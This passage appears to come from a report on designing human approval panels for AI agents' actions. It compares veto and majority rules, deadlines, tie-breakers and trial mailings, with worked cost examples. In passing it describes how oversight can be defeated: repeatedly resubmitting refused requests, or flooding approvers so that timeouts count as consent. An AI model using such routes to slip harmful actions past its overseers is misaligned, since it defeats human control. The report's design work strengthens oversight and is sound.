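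Human panels are slower, so their approvals have more time to go out of date. Suppose three overseers all approve an action, and their response times are independent and exponentially distributed with mean T. If any overseer can veto the action, the system must wait for all three, and the first approval is on average 1.5T old when the last arrives. Under majority rule, the system needs only two approvals, and the first is on average 0.5T old when the second arrives. If something relevant changes about once every 10T, the first approval is out of date by then 13% of the time under the veto rule and 5% under majority rule. A system that acts on people's approvals should therefore check, just before acting, that the facts those people relied on still hold.

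The same design limits how often an agent can resubmit a refused request, and accepts a new attempt only if something has changed. This makes a veto rule safer. In the earlier example, ten attempts got 24% of harmful requests past three overseers with vetoes, but two attempts would get only 5% through. But a limit can be too strict, because some refusals have harmless causes. In an emulated network, immediately resending commands refused for an outdated version raised the share that arrived on time from 77.3% to 89.9%.

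*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a simpler arrangement called an approval gate. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions, then allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The rules sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Bengio and colleagues describe another in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, in which a person can approve, edit or reject each action. Neither description includes a vote, so an organisation that wants several people to decide would have to add a voting rule itself.

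| Design | Who judges | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| EU two-person rule | Two people | Act on the match or not |
| GitHub deployment | One of up to six people | Approve or reject |
| *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* | Six programs and a channel to a person | Approve, reject or escalate |
| Liu and colleagues | A program, which can refer a case to a person | Approve, fetch evidence, refuse or refer |
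| Approval gate | Fixed rules, then a person | Refuse, allow or ask |
| LangChain | A person | Approve, edit or reject |

### Ways out of a deadlock

A deployment needs a rule for handling requests when overseers disagree or fail to answer. The table compares several options for three overseers from the running example, each with a veto. In the second and third rows, the deadline is twice the average answer time, so each answer has a 13.5% chance of arriving too late.

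| What ends the wait | Safe requests approved | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, everyone must answer | 72.9% | 2.7% |
| Deadline, missing answers count as blocks | 47.1% | 1.7% |
| Deadline, missing answers count as approvals | 76.2% | 6.1% |
| An equally good fourth person settles split votes | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| A better fourth person settles split votes | 98.6% | 9.0% |
| A fourth person who approves everything settles split votes | 99.9% | 65.7% |

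**Time-out to block.** Blocking a request when an overseer misses the deadline increases false blocks, especially if the deadline is short. With a deadline of twice the average answer time, over half of safe requests are blocked, many of them only because someone was slow. Doubling that deadline cuts the chance that at least one of the three answers is late from 35% to 5%.

A **time-out to approve** more than doubles false approvals, from 2.7% to 6.1%. The table probably understates the danger because it assumes that people are equally slow with safe and harmful requests, but an overseer may put off a request because it looks odd. Silence would then be a mild warning, yet it would count as consent. An attacker could also send a flood of requests and wait for the timers to run out. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers at Google DeepMind already anticipate attacks designed to exhaust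 the people who approve an agent's actions. A time-out to approve makes sense mainly when waiting does damage and someone can undo the action, as when an agent asks to lock an account that an intruder is using.

Sending split votes to a tie-breaker greatly reduces false blocks, but it can remove most of the protection that the veto gave. If the tie-breaker is no better than the three panel members and decides alone, the error rates are exactly those of a majority vote among the three, so the organisation could have counted the votes and avoided the extra review and delay. If the tie-breaker is a hurried manager who approves everything, an action needs only one approval from the panel to go ahead.

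Escalation is worthwhile when the next person judges better, as the arbitrators of disputed mammograms may. The better fourth person in the table approves 95% of safe requests and 10% of harmful ones. Escalating to that person is better than letting each block stand as long as a harmful action does less than about 400 times as much damage as a safe one does good. The tie-breaker should see the vote count, the objection and the evidence for it.

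If overseers disagree about an action, the agent could start with a smaller, reversible version. For example, it could send an email to 500 customers before sending it to all 50,000. If replies from the 500 reveal a mistake 80% of the time before the rest go out, the expected damage from a harmful email falls to about 21% of what the full mailing would cause (1% from the trial plus a fifth of the remaining 99%). Overseers will probably be more willing to approve a trial, so more harmful actions will start, but each will do less damage on average. Safe actions will take longer. This works only if someone reads the replies and the overseers judge the full mailing afresh instead of treating it as already approved.

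**Sequential review that stops at the first refusal** saves some of the reviewing work of a veto, but a safe action that everyone approves waits 3T, compared with 1.83T when all three reviewers read it at once. It can also raise false approvals if later reviewers rely on earlier answers. It therefore suits actions that are not urgent, preferably with the earlier answers hidden.

### Three requests

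An organisation can use the stakes ratio B to choose a rule for a particular request. The amounts below are invented, but the method would also work with the organisation's own estimates. "Attentive" overseers are those in the running example. "Busy" overseers approve 86.4% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and are assumed to approve 97% of safe ones.

| | Edit to a file with saved earlier versions | Email to 50,000 customers | Permanent deletion of production data |
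|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if safe | $5 | $2,000 | $500 |
| Loss if harmful | $20 | $60,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Share of requests that are harmful | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Stakes ratio B | 0.04 | 0.61 | 20.2 |
| Best choice, attentive and independent | No approval | Majority of three | Veto for everyone |
| Best choice, half of judgments shared | No approval | Majority of three | Refuse without a vote |
| Best choice, busy | No approval | Veto for each of three | Refuse without a vote |
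| If nobody answers in time | Not applicable | Hold | Block |

Letting the agent make every file edit gains $475 per 100 requests. One attentive overseer would reduce that to about $440, because blocking one safe edit in ten loses more money than the harmful edits do. A panel of three that required only one approval would gain about $6 more than having no review. But even if it stopped at the first approval, its roughly 112 reviews would cost over $60, at 33 seconds each and $60 an hour. The organisation should keep a log and an easy way to restore the file, and save its overseers' attention for other requests.

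For the email, a majority vote of three attentive overseers gains about $165,000 per 100 emails, compared with $140,000 for one overseer or for three who can each veto. The three might be someone who knows the offer, someone who knows the mailing list and a lawyer. If they share half their judgments, a majority vote is still best, but its advantage over one overseer halves. If they are busy, a majority vote would approve 95% of harmful emails and gain only $82,000, compared with $101,000 if each can veto.

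The trial mailing increases the gain more than either rule does. If it limits the damage to 21% as described above, the organisation would gain about $172,000 with a majority vote of busy overseers, more than it gains with attentive overseers and no trial. Almost all of that comes from the trial, since sending every email after a trial without review would gain $171,000. The organisation would then do better to assign someone to read the first replies than to add overseers. If the overseers don't respond, the email should wait unless the offer is about to expire, and even then the agent could send only the trial.

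For the deletion, three attentive, independent overseers with vetoes gain about $91,000 per 1,000 requests. Five gain about $268,000 because they let through fewer harmful deletions. A majority vote of three would lose about $1.7 million. But the gains from vetoes depend on the overseers' independence. If half the judgments are shared, both veto panels lose more than $1 million, and the two extra people barely help. Busy overseers with vetoes would do even worse. An organisation should not let a vote authorise a permanent deletion at these stakes unless it has tested its overseers with planted requests and found that they rarely miss the same dangers.

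It could change the action instead. Suppose the agent moves the data to a locked store for 30 days before deleting it, someone notices 95% of harmful deletions in that time, and restoring the data costs $5,000. The average loss from a harmful request then falls from $1 million to about $55,000, which is 110 times the gain from a safe one. With attentive overseers, a majority vote becomes the best of the three-person rules, even if they share half their judgments. Busy overseers would still each need a veto, but they would gain about $99,000 per 1,000 requests instead of losing millions. The final deletion should wait until someone has checked whether any program or person tried to use the data during the 30 days.
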